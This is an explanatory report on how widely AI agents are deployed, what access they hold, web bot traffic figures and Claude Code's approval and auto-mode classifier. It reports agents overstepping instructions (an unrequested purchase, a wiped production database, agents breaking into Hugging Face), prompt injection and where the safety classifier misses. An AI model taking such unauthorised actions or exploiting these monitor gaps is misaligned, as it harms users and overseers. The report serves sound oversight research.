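# AI Agents on the Internet: How Widely They Are Deployed, What They Can Access, and What This Means for Loss of Control

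## What AI agents are and how they get access to systems

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions and respond to their results. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and on their own they take in and produce text. Agents search and buy on websites, write and run code, answer customers, and process documents inside companies. A person or an employer has usually given the agent its access, but some agents have reached systems that nobody meant them to reach. Both kinds of access are relevant to a long-standing concern in AI research that people could lose control of AI systems and be unable to regain it.

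### The agent loop

A model without tools can only list steps for its user to carry out. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the user of such a model as its hands, because the person opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email.

With tools, an AI system can carry out steps that a person would otherwise do. A developer gives the model a list of tools with descriptions, and the model can then respond with a tool call, which is structured text requesting one action, such as loading a page, running a command or sending a message. Software around the model, which engineers call the harness, runs the action and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then makes another tool call or gives a final answer. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, this cycle repeats until the task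 is done. GitHub, the code-hosting company, describes its use of the same design in *The agent loop*. Each pass is one call to the model, which receives the full conversation history, including all earlier tool calls and results. Anthropic says that a question about which files are in a folder typically takes two or three passes, while reworking part of a program and updating its tests typically takes dozens of tool calls.

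Every action goes through the harness, so the harness can pause before a tool call and ask a person to confirm it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes such approval checkpoints as governing an agent's autonomy, the degree to which it can choose and execute actions independently. Many products also offer an auto-approve setting, which lets the agent act without asking a person to confirm each tool call.

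### Rebooking a flight

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move a Friday flight to Saturday. To do this, the agent needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let whoever holds them use an account or system.

| Tool call | Credential | What the traveller may be unable to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox for the booking | Access token for the email account | Nothing changes, but private mail enters the text the model works from |
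| Open the booking on the airline's website | Airline password, or a browser with an open session | Nothing yet |
| Compare Saturday flights | None | Nothing |
| Enter the passport number | The airline session | Whoever runs the page now has the number |
| Confirm the change | The airline session | The Friday seat goes back on sale |
| Pay the difference | Stored bank card | The money leaves; a refund depends on the fare |
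| Email the hotel about the new date | Email token that also allows sending | Nobody can unsend the message |

An early mistake carries through to later steps. If the agent picks the wrong booking out of the mailbox, it can complete every later step correctly and still cancel the wrong trip. Asking the user to confirm just before the cancellation would probably catch the mistake, while a report at the end would come too late to prevent it.

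No single rule determines which of an agent's steps need a person's approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, consider a product that allows passport data to go only to recognised airlines. This is too strict for a customer who wants to use a small specialist booking service, and too permissive for one who never wants to share the data.

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 30 countries back, listed planning and booking travel among the tasks that agents could not yet perform, because failure rates rise with the length of the task. Agents have improved since. The credentials in the table would be at risk whether or not agents were reliable, and an unreliable agent with a stored bank card is no safer than a reliable one.

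### How people hand over access

An agent can reach the same data in several ways. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gives the example of ChatGPT, which can access a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if the user supplies the login, or by running code with a token for Google's programming interface.

An agent that controls a browser can use any account the user is logged in to there, and its clicks may look like the user's to the website. This access is user-authorized, meaning that the user has granted it, whether or not the website's operator permits it. It also tends to lack fine-grained controls. When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked the user to approve every action covered by a permission policy. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission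 settings for that browser and accessed Gmail freely.

A shared password gives more access than an open session does, because the holder can log in again later, from another machine, and often change the account's settings. The user can revoke that access only by changing the password. An access token is narrower, at least in principle. A service issues it to one program, can limit it to, for example, reading mail but not sending it, and can cancel it without changing the password.

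Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Companies and hobbyists publish MCP servers, small programs that offer sets of tools, and any application that supports the standard can use them. There are servers for searching for event tickets, editing documents and sending cryptocurrency. Even with MCP, a server that accesses a private account needs a token or key for it.

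The broadest access an agent can get is use of a whole computer, either by running commands or by controlling the mouse and keyboard. Such an agent may be able to reach every file its user can, every account the user is logged in to, and every password or token stored on the disk. Access can also be hard to withdraw. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw permission to read or delete the files in a folder. New sessions started without that permission, but old sessions kept it when the user reopened them.

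In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish between an agent's affordances, which are the actions its surroundings make possible, and its permissions, which are the actions people have authorised. Much of the trouble arises when an agent can do more than it is authorised to do. For example, a traveller might authorise an agent to change one flight, but the open airline session would also allow it to cancel every trip in the account. The standard remedy in computer security is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

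### Reading, writing and sandboxes

Read access lets an agent see data, while write access lets it change things such as files, bank balances or inboxes. Use is shifting toward write access. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, classified 177,436 publicly available MCP tools and used download counts to estimate their use. Tools that act on the outside world rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. Stein could not observe whether agents called the tools after people downloaded them.

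Reading is also risky, because whatever the agent reads becomes part of the model's input. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in text that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. Models cannot reliably distinguish such text from a user's request. Model Context Protocol (2026), written by the standard's maintainers, describes a demonstration in which researchers put malicious instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event, targeting an agent that could read the calendar and run code on the user's machine. It also uses programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The flight agent meets all three conditions because it can send email and reads the traveller's mail, some of which comes from strangers.

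MCP lets a tool's author label it as read-only or destructive, and a harness can use these labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. But a dishonest server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so the maintainers call the labels hints and point to network controls and sandboxing for a guarantee.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems and the internet. If an agent inside one runs faulty code or wipes a disk, it damages only a disposable copy. But most useful work requires some outside access. A fully closed sandbox would make the flight agent safe, but the agent couldn't do its job without the mailbox, the airline and the card. In practice, developers allow some access, such as to a list of permitted websites, and the protection then depends on what they allow and on the software that enforces those limits.

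### Number, access and autonomy

Claims that agents are spreading can mean that more agents are running, that each can access more, or that each acts for longer without a person checking. Stein distinguishes an agent's access, which depends on its tools, from its autonomy, which depends on how people have configured the system.

The number of AI agents, what each can access, and how long each acts without a human check can change independently. Suppose a travel company has ten agents that can only read a timetable, and a clerk must approve every tool call in advance. If the company adds 990 copies and hires clerks to match, it has a hundred times as many agents, but each agent's access and time without a check stay the same. If it instead gives the original ten access to the customer payment system, only their access grows. If it instead leaves their access unchanged but turns on auto-approve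 overnight, only the time without a check grows, to as much as eight hours.

Reid and colleagues expect human-speed oversight to reach its limit as agents multiply, so adding agents will often mean less checking of each one unless someone pays for more oversight. Copies of one agent also share its flaws, so a thousand of them can make the same mistake at once.

Published figures often do not measure any of these quantities directly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of the MCP software kits above 400 million, a fourfold increase this year. That is good evidence of interest among programmers, but automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and the figure cannot be converted into a number of agents. Another popular measure is the length of task that an agent can complete, based on the time a human professional would need. This measures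 ability but not how closely people supervise the agent. Someone may still confirm every step taken by an agent that can do a day's work, and much weaker agents may run all night unsupervised.

### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Published definitions differ mainly on how hard regaining control must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that it be extremely costly or impossible, while the 2025 edition required only that there be "no clear path" to it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 wording because a narrow definition reserves emergency planning for catastrophes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more broadly, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

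Read literally, the European wording covers things that already happen. Stix and colleagues, of the research organisation Apollo Research, give two examples. OpenAI's browser agent Operator made a purchase without asking, although its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. A coding agent wiped a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. They class both as "deviation" and reserve the term loss of control for events above roughly $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold they adapt from a US government risk assessment. They defend this threshold partly by pointing to the 130 works they reviewed, in which all 12 scenarios concrete enough for a damage estimate fell above it. This is weaker support than it appears, since people who write scenarios about AI catastrophe naturally describe very damaging events. Stix and colleagues also use the same dollar estimate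 for how bad an event is and how hard it is to stop, but these can differ for agents on the internet. A program that kept copying itself among a few hundred neglected servers might do little damage and still be very hard to get rid of.

Several lesser failures can look like loss of control in a headline. In an accident, the agent makes a mistake while carrying out its user's request. Stein cites mistakes by agents in live use that exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. In misuse, a person directs the agent toward harm. For example, criminals have manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency, but in those cases the criminals had control of the agents. An agent exceeds its instructions when it takes a step that they ruled out or did not cover, as Operator did, but its user can normally still shut it down. An unauthorized action is a step that neither the agent's user, nor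 its developer, nor the owner of the affected system permitted. Any of these failures could become loss of control if the agent kept running after people tried to stop it, for instance by self-replicating, which means setting up a running copy of itself on other computers.

People can also give control away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control as a form of loss of control, alongside AI systems actively undermining the measures meant to restrain them. It adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

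The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for active loss of control: the AI system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must have deployed it where it has or can gain the opportunity. Laboratory tests mainly address the first two. The third depends on the importance of the systems an agent touches and on its access and permissions, which are facts about deployment that can be checked. In February the report judged that current AI systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, and in August the Singapore Consensus still found evidence only of component capabilities, not of systems able to cause a full loss of control. In July, between the two publications, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and some people now warn of AI systems taking over large parts of the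 internet. What does the current deployment of agents show about the risk of active loss of control?

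## How much web traffic comes from AI agents

On June 3, 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people in web traffic. A bot is any program that sends requests to websites automatically, and Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. According to TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*, Prince attributed the change to the rapid growth of traffic from AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) equated bots with agents and reported that "agentic bots" accounted for 57.4% of all web traffic.

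On sites that use Cloudflare, about 57% of requests for web pages came from automated software of all kinds, according to the company's data. Most of that software is probably not AI agents, so the figure does not show that agents are the web's main users.

### What Cloudflare counts

Cloudflare's 57% covers only requests for HTML files, which hold a web page's text and structure. When someone opens a page, the browser also requests its pictures, style sheets and scripts, often dozens of files, while a crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically, for example to build a search index or collect training data) often takes only the HTML. Counting only HTML requests therefore raises bots' share. When Cloudflare counts requests for files of every type, people still make 66% of them, as heise online's *Bots übernehmen Internet früher als gedacht* pointed out.

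Page requests are a reasonable measure because they come closer to what most people mean by a visit, but they leave out most of what people do online. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* lists streaming, apps, gaming and email among the omissions.

The figure also covers only Cloudflare's customers. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear on the company's blog, puts more than 20% of the web behind its network. This sample is very large but not random, since sites that have trouble with bots have more reason to sign up.

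Cloudflare also has to estimate which requests come from bots. Cloudflare's *Bot classes* explains that each request gets a score from 1 to 99, with scores below 30 counted as automated and the rest as human. A machine-learning model makes most of these detections, according to Cloudflare's technical documentation. The score does not show whether a language model is involved, so the 57% can include search engine crawlers, programs that check whether a site is online, criminals' password-guessing scripts and agents comparing flights.

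Many of these programs are much older than AI agents. Rynne Whitnah, a technical lead at IBM, says in IBM's *The web's top user?* that bots have in a sense outnumbered people online for a long time. She thinks Cloudflare is mostly detecting scrapers and indexing, and that a Google feature that stores copies of pages and serves them to readers probably lowers the human count. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Thales, a French security company, dates the crossover to 2023 and puts bots at 53% of traffic in 2026. No single company can see the whole web, and Cloudflare and Thales disagree by three years about when bots overtook people.

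Prince called the data "a bit messy" in replies about when bot traffic had overtaken human traffic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online*. He added that bots were clearly ahead by then. His caution about the date makes sense, because a share that fluctuates can cross 50% several times, and TechSpot saw a bot share of about 56% that had reached 62% within the previous week. Cloudflare later settled on May as the month bots overtook humans.

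The regional figures are another reason for caution. SiliconANGLE reports that bots account for 68.6% of traffic from North America and, at peak hours, 97% of traffic from Gibraltar. The Gibraltar figure is probably high because servers there send many automated requests, not because residents use agents for nearly all their browsing. If so, the regional split mostly shows where the servers are.

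### What the crawlers are for

Weiss and her colleagues describe the crossover as a threshold for "agent traffic", but their figure covers all non-human traffic. Their own breakdown of crawler requests suggests that much of this traffic does not come from agents. In June 2026, 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare had identified were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. Mixed-use crawlers, which combine training with search or with fetching pages for agents, made over 36%, and Cloudflare cannot tell which purpose a given request serves. The most important example is Google's main crawler, which gathers pages for both Google's search engine and its AI products.

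Subtracting both groups from 100% leaves at most about 12% of identified crawler requests, which includes crawling purely for search and fetching pages because a user asked a question. If none of the mixed-use requests were for training, up to 48% of identified crawler requests could serve users or search. Requests made on a user's behalf could be any share below that, and Cloudflare's categories do not narrow the range further.

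These percentages can't be multiplied by the 57% bot share to estimate agents' share of page requests, because they cover only crawlers with an identified purpose. The true share could be lower than the resulting 7% to 27%, since many bots hide their purpose or have nothing to do with AI, or higher, since agents that operate an ordinary browser are not crawlers and so aren't counted.

The mix also varies a lot from site to site. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) uses the publication's own server logs. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, made 790 requests a day, while ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, made 11,100. Anthropic's equivalents made 2,000 and 5,100 respectively. Fetching for users far exceeded crawling for training on this site, the reverse of what one might expect from Cloudflare's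 breakdown. A trade publication full of how-to articles is the kind of source a chatbot would look up, so its logs may not be typical either.

### Growth from a small base

HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) separates agents from crawlers more clearly. It sorts what it calls AI-driven traffic into training crawlers, scrapers that fetch current information for AI products, and agents that navigate pages, fill in forms or buy things. Agent traffic grew 7,851% in 2025. The company sells bot detection, and its data come from customers' websites.

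An increase of 7,851% means that traffic reached about 80 times its earlier level. That percentage alone gives little indication of how much agent traffic there is, because a website would show about the same increase whether it went from 10 agent requests a day to 795 or from 10 million to 795 million. HUMAN Security does not publish the starting volume but acknowledges that it was "a very low base".

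The company does give shares, which are more useful. Agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. Total AI-driven traffic rose 187% between January and December, so with January's total set at 100 units, the shares convert to rough volumes:

| Type of traffic | January 2025 | December 2025 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | 90 | 212 | 122 |
| Scrapers | 10 | 69 | 59 |
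| Agents | Close to 0 | 5 | 5 at most |

Training crawlers grew only 136% over those months but added about 25 times as much traffic as agents did. These figures cover only AI-driven traffic, which is one part of all automated traffic. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), the company's chief executive, Stu Solomon, said that about 2% of the online traffic his company observed was agentic. That suggests more agent traffic than the report's 1.7%, which is a share of the much smaller AI-driven total. The report is the better source because it defines its categories, but it gives OpenAI's share of AI-driven traffic as about 69% in the text and 61.9% in a chart.

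Agents' share in December depends heavily on what counts as an agent. HUMAN Security classes a chatbot as scraping when it fetches pages to answer a question. But a chatbot that reads a page and then decides which one to open next is also an agent, even if it only reads. Counting every scraper as an agent would raise the share from 1.7% to about a quarter. That would be an overcount, since some scrapers just collect prices on a schedule. The narrower category is more relevant to loss of control because it contains the systems that can change things on other people's websites.

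Most agent activity looks harmless. HUMAN Security found 77% of agent traffic on product and search pages, 8.8% on account pages, 5% on login and other authentication pages and 2.3% at checkout. The company takes the checkout visits as evidence that agents complete purchases without direct human involvement. The page data cannot show this, because an agent that fills the basket and then waits for its user to confirm the payment would visit much the same sequence of pages.

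Cloudflare has also published a growth figure without a starting volume. In October, it announced that daily requests from AI agents on its network had risen more than 1,700% in a year, to over 18 times the earlier level. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) calls agents the fastest-growing part of automated traffic, which is plausible given that they barely existed two years ago.

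Prince forecasts that automated traffic will reach a thousand times human traffic within about five years, assuming human traffic stays roughly level, according to Teknófilo's *Cloudflare prevé 1.000 veces más tráfico de bots que de personas*. Starting from June's ratio of about 1.35 to 1, automated traffic would need to grow almost fourfold every year. HUMAN Security measured growth of 23.5% for automated traffic and 3.1% for human traffic in 2025. At those rates, the ratio would be a little over 3 to 1 after five years. If all automated traffic grew as fast as the AI-driven part did in 2025, the ratio would be around 260 to 1. In November 2025, Prince expected automated traffic to overtake human traffic in the second half of 2027, and in March 2026 he moved that to the first half. His forecasts have so far been too slow, which gives this one some credibility, but he also sells the services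 that websites would need if it came true.

### Measurements from autumn 2026

The most detailed figures since the summer come from DataDome, another company that sells protection against bots. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests from what the company calls AI agents in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5% more than in the previous quarter. The label is misleading because two of Meta's crawlers made 49.7% of those requests, and the total also includes other companies' training and search crawlers.

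DataDome separately counts requests from agentic browsers, which are browsers that an AI system operates. They made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August. AI requests of all kinds averaged about 8.3 billion a month that quarter, so September's agentic browser requests equalled roughly 0.7% of a typical month's total. Like HUMAN Security's 1.7%, this figure excludes agents that the company failed to recognise.

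A single product can change these numbers quickly. Meta's personal agent Muse, which works in a browser on a cloud server, became fully available on September 22. It made a third of all agentic browser requests that month, though it was fully available for only nine days. Excluding Muse, these requests still more than tripled from August to September. But requests from Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, fell 65% between July and September.

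In DataDome's sample, 8.9% of Muse's requests went to sensitive pages, such as logins, payment pages and forms. Forms made up about 7% of all its requests, and login pages about 1%. This is evidence that agents open or submit many forms, but not that they do anything risky with them, because a form can be anything from a newsletter sign-up to a loan application.

### Requests and numbers of agents

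None of these companies reports how many agents are running, and the number of requests is a poor guide. An agent can read pages much faster than a person and has less reason to stop after a few. SiliconANGLE gives the example of someone shopping for shoes, who might look at four or five websites, while a chatbot given the same job might search up to 5,000. The 5,000 figure is an illustration that nobody seems to have measured. Sandi Besen, a research engineer at IBM, estimates that a research agent makes about 20 searches for one question.

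Agents could make most page requests even if people still did nearly all tasks themselves. Suppose a person opens 5 pages to complete a task and an agent opens 100. If people gave agents 5% of their tasks, agents would make slightly more than half of all page requests. If an agent opened 5,000 pages per task, giving agents one task in a thousand would be enough.

Web traffic counts can also understate agent activity. Some agents load hardly any web pages because they use programming interfaces, through which software exchanges data directly. The brokerage company Alpaca reported that agents' share of calls to its interface rose from single digits in late 2025 to 30% in early 2026, according to Osmonbekov. An agent that can trade shares matters more than one that reads product reviews, but it would add almost nothing to a count of HTML requests. Agents that work on files inside a company's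 own network may not appear in web traffic at all.

### Agents that look like people

Whether a website can recognise an agent depends largely on where the agent runs. Muse runs on cloud servers, and 99.3% of its requests in DataDome's sample came from cloud and content-delivery networks. A website can see that such requests came from a data centre rather than a home. If an agent operates the user's own browser, its requests come from the user's device and home internet connection, and they carry the cookies that keep the user logged in. The website then has to rely on behaviour, such as typing speed or mouse movements, and some agents imitate people closely enough to get past filters that check for this.

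Stricter filters catch more agents but also block more people. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study that found detection systems partially blocked 7% to 15% of real traffic by mistake. Errors of that size make it hard to measure agent traffic, which may be only a percent or two of the total.

Most bots that websites can recognise identify themselves in the user agent, a line of text sent with every request, for example as GPTBot. But a program can put any name there. HUMAN Security compared these names with other signals and found that a significant portion of requests claiming to come from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity did not come from those companies' systems. Attackers use these names because many websites let well-known AI crawlers through. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare*, found that the apparent largest AI crawler on his own site was a program using a nonprofit's name while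 searching for passwords and keys. Some of the traffic that reports attribute to AI companies therefore comes from attackers.

A website can check the name a bot gives by comparing the bot's internet address with the list of addresses that the named company publishes for its bots. Search Engine Journal did this for its own logs and could verify most of the large crawlers. The method fails for agents that run on people's own machines, because their addresses belong to home internet providers. The publication notes that requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, remain unverified for this reason.

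### Signed requests

Cryptographic signatures offer a stronger check. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature from details such as the website's address and an expiry time. The website uses the public key to check that the signature matches those details. An impostor who copies the agent's name cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. A signature copied from an earlier request soon expires and does not work on other websites.

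Cloudflare has proposed a system called Web Bot Auth that lets agents sign their requests to websites. If most agents did so, websites could count them directly. Visa and Mastercard built their schemes for shopping agents on Web Bot Auth so that shops can tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026). Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*. But each entry is a product or service, and one product may run millions of sessions.

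A valid signature identifies the company behind an agent but not the person using it. In an example from Cloudflare, retold by Biometric Update, an assistant named Ezra runs errands for four clients. If a bank notices that one client is using her to guess passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. AI agents put websites in the same position, because thousands of users may arrive through one service and look identical. Banks have particular trouble because they must know whether a login comes from a customer or from software acting for one. In November, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, a company that verifies people's identities, proposed a system in which an agent would also pass on limited information about its user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) presents the proposal as a starting point for collaboration, and the two companies are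 still forming a working group.

Signing is also voluntary. A website could refuse automated visitors that don't sign, but it would first have to recognise them as automated, which is the original problem. Someone who runs an agent from a home computer may have no company to sign for it, and someone who wants to commit fraud has reason not to sign. The same applies to an agent that has escaped its developer's control. Signatures would make it easier to count and block agents that companies operate openly, but the agents people most urgently need to find could still pass as ordinary visitors.

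## Coding agents and how often people approve their actions

A website's logs show what an agent requested, but not whether anyone was supervising it. The agent's developer can see more, and Anthropic has released unusually detailed figures, mostly about its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two kinds of data. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions. For agents that other companies build on Claude through its programming interface, it could examine only individual tool calls, without linking them into sessions. It sampled 998,481 of these calls, nearly half of them for software engineering. Because privacy constraints kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, they used Claude to rate how risky each call was and whether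 a person was involved. They checked Claude's ratings against internal data where they could.

### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic measured the length of turns, which begin when Claude starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell a little, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. A programmer who starts 50 turns a day would have a turn this long about once every 20 working days.

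Turn length is only a rough guide to supervision, because a user may watch all of a 45-minute turn or look away during a 45-second one. A faster model also finishes the same work in a shorter turn. But the increase in turn length did not jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were also changing how they worked.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the longest turns, which last about 42 minutes, with an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two numbers are not directly comparable because METR's figure is human working time. A 50% success rate is also a low bar for saying that a model can handle a task by itself.

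Data from Anthropic's staff support the idea better. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, these users know the tool unusually well, and Claude judged which tasks succeeded.

If the overhang is real, agents could become much more autonomous without any improvement in the models, because people would only have to change their settings. The gap may have widened since February. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR later estimated "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on the same kind of measure.

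### Auto-approve and interruptions

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic explains that new users approve each action, while experienced ones let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong.

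This is plausible, but the experienced group is unusual. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start. They may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction.

The interruptions are also weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some corrections may have prevented damage, but preventing damage was not itself one of the five most common reasons.

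Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Stopping to ask helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but not when it is confident and wrong.

### Irreversible actions per million

In the sample of calls from other companies' agents, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of all calls in the sample, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

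All three figures are Claude's judgments. When Anthropic's staff checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates can also miss human involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot observe it. Some of the riskiest-looking calls were probably security tests rather than real actions.

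A rate of 0.8% means 8,000 irreversible actions per million tool calls. Most are probably minor, since Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. A single task can involve dozens of calls. If every call had the same independent chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 50 calls would have about a 33% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. These actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, though, so many tasks would include none and some several.

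Anthropic does not report how many irreversible actions happened without a person involved. If the share were the same as for all calls, it would be at least 27%, or about 2,200 per million calls. The share could well be higher for difficult work, because people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

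### Approval fatigue

Until August, Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer that can do anything from listing files to erasing a disk. A programmer might get dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day. When people stop paying attention to what they are approving, it is called approval fatigue.

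Developers describe different problems with approval requests. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers to turn off permission checks entirely. Hightower (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes trying to decipher an eight-line command that looks like random characters. The command in his example is hard to understand, so even a well-rested reviewer might do no better.

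Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone does not show that users were careless, because nearly all the requests may have been safe. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another design.

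Users' settings are better evidence that many had abandoned the default of approving each command. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run any program, so they amounted to approving almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests.

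### How auto mode checks an action

On August 14, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode is a form of auto-approve in which a second AI model classifies each action as safe or dangerous and decides whether it can go ahead. Users can still choose another mode. Auto mode remained optional at first for large companies and API customers, but Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on those three plans.

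Anthropic's August announcement says that every tool call goes through the classifier, but the company's earlier engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, lists exceptions. File reads and searches skip the classifier because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder also skip it, on the grounds that programmers can review them through version control, software that keeps earlier copies of files. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

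Suppose a user types "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and some branches exist only on the user's machine while others sit on a server that colleagues share. In an incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, the agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode should handle such a command as follows:

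1. The harness sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving. It also leaves out the contents of files and web pages, where an outsider could have planted instructions.
2. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the command, the harness runs it.
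3. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier reasons through the case step by step. Here it should find that the request was vague, that the deletion is irreversible and that the user may have meant only the local branches.
4. The agent receives the refusal and the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer approach rather than a way around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

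The step-by-step reasoning prevents many false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted to reduce interruptions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. In a small set of real dangerous actions, the share that got through rose from 6.6% with the quick check alone to 17% with the full process.

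### How much auto mode misses

Most of the published tests come from Anthropic or from companies it hired. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review* summarises an independent stress test.

| Test material | Number of cases | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions at Anthropic that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 actions | 17% (about 9) |
| Synthetic attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% (57) |
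| Dangerous commands in a study with paid testers | 1,053 commands | 11% (116) |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic's fixes | Not stated | 7% |
| Prompt injections by Trajectory Labs, a testing company | 720 attempts | 0% |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests in the independent test | 128 scenarios | 81% |

The 17% miss rate comes closest to ordinary use, because the agents were trying to help and took real actions that nobody had authorised. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

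The 81% comes from scenarios that the testers made ambiguous on purpose, so it does not predict how often auto mode fails in normal work. But it does show a weakness in the design, since many of the risky changes were made by editing project files, which the classifier never checks. Restoring an edited file through version control does not undo the effects on a live system that has already used the new settings.

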